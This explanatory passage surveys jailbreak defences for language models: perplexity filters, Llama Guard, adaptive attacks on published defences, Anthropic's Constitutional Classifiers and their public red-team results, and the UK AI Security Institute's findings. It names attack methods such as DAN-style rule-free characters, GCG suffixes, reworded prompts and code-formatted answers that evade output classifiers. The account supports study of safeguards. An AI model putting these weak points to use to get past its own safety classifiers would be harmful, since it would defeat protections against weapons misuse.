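Low perplexity shows only that a text resembles ordinary writing. AutoDAN's prefixes also resemble each other, because they all descend from handwritten jailbreaks in the DAN series. A classifier trained on many such prompts could learn to recognise when a prompt gives the model a character without rules, even if the exact wording is new.

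Automatic methods can produce readable jailbreaks without copying human ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues therefore thought some researchers were too optimistic in arguing that handwritten jailbreaks were easy to block because people could write only a limited number of them. Shen and colleagues found that small changes in wording can restore much of a jailbreak's success, which also limits the effectiveness of blocking known prompts.

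Safety classifiers avoid some of this problem by evaluating content. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, is a Llama-2-7B model trained to sort prompts and answers into risk categories. An input classifier checks the user's message, where AutoDAN leaves the harmful request in plain words. An output classifier checks the model's answer, where the wording of the jailbreak matters much less because bomb-making instructions look much the same whether a GCG suffix or a role-play produced them.

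Classifiers also make mistakes, and attackers can look for wordings that cause them. Khachaturov and Mullins point out that strict settings cause false alarms, that a second language model needs extra memory or paid access, and that blocking a finished answer wastes the computation used to write it. An output classifier also can't stop a jailbreak if it doesn't recognise the harmful output, such as an answer in code.

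### Classifiers on deployed models

Most of the defences above did well against attacks designed before the defence existed. A fairer test lets the attacker adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

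*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier trained on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mostly about chemical, biological and similar weapons. The examples included translations and versions disguised with known jailbreaks. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic tested the classifiers by paying people to try to break them.

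In the first test, the participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one approach that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of them succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a second version and tested it on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

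Anthropic put the second version online for a week of public testing in February 2025, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This result is compatible with the 4.4% figure because that figure measures resistance to a fixed set of prompts, while the participants could learn from every failure.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version of the system that needs less computation and fixes some of its weaknesses. The new output check examines the answer together with the conversation, since an answer can look harmless without the question. A lightweight first check covers all messages and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. The system also uses the model's internal activations, much as Yin and colleagues' detector does. In production, it refused 0.05% of requests. After more than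 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody had found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Those tests allowed any kind of attack, so they don't give separate success rates for GCG and AutoDAN. They also covered a narrow range of dangerous subjects. For other requests, such as writing a scam email, the only defenses may be the model's safety training and any general filters the company uses.

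In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute said that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that they had become much harder to find. Experts needed about ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.
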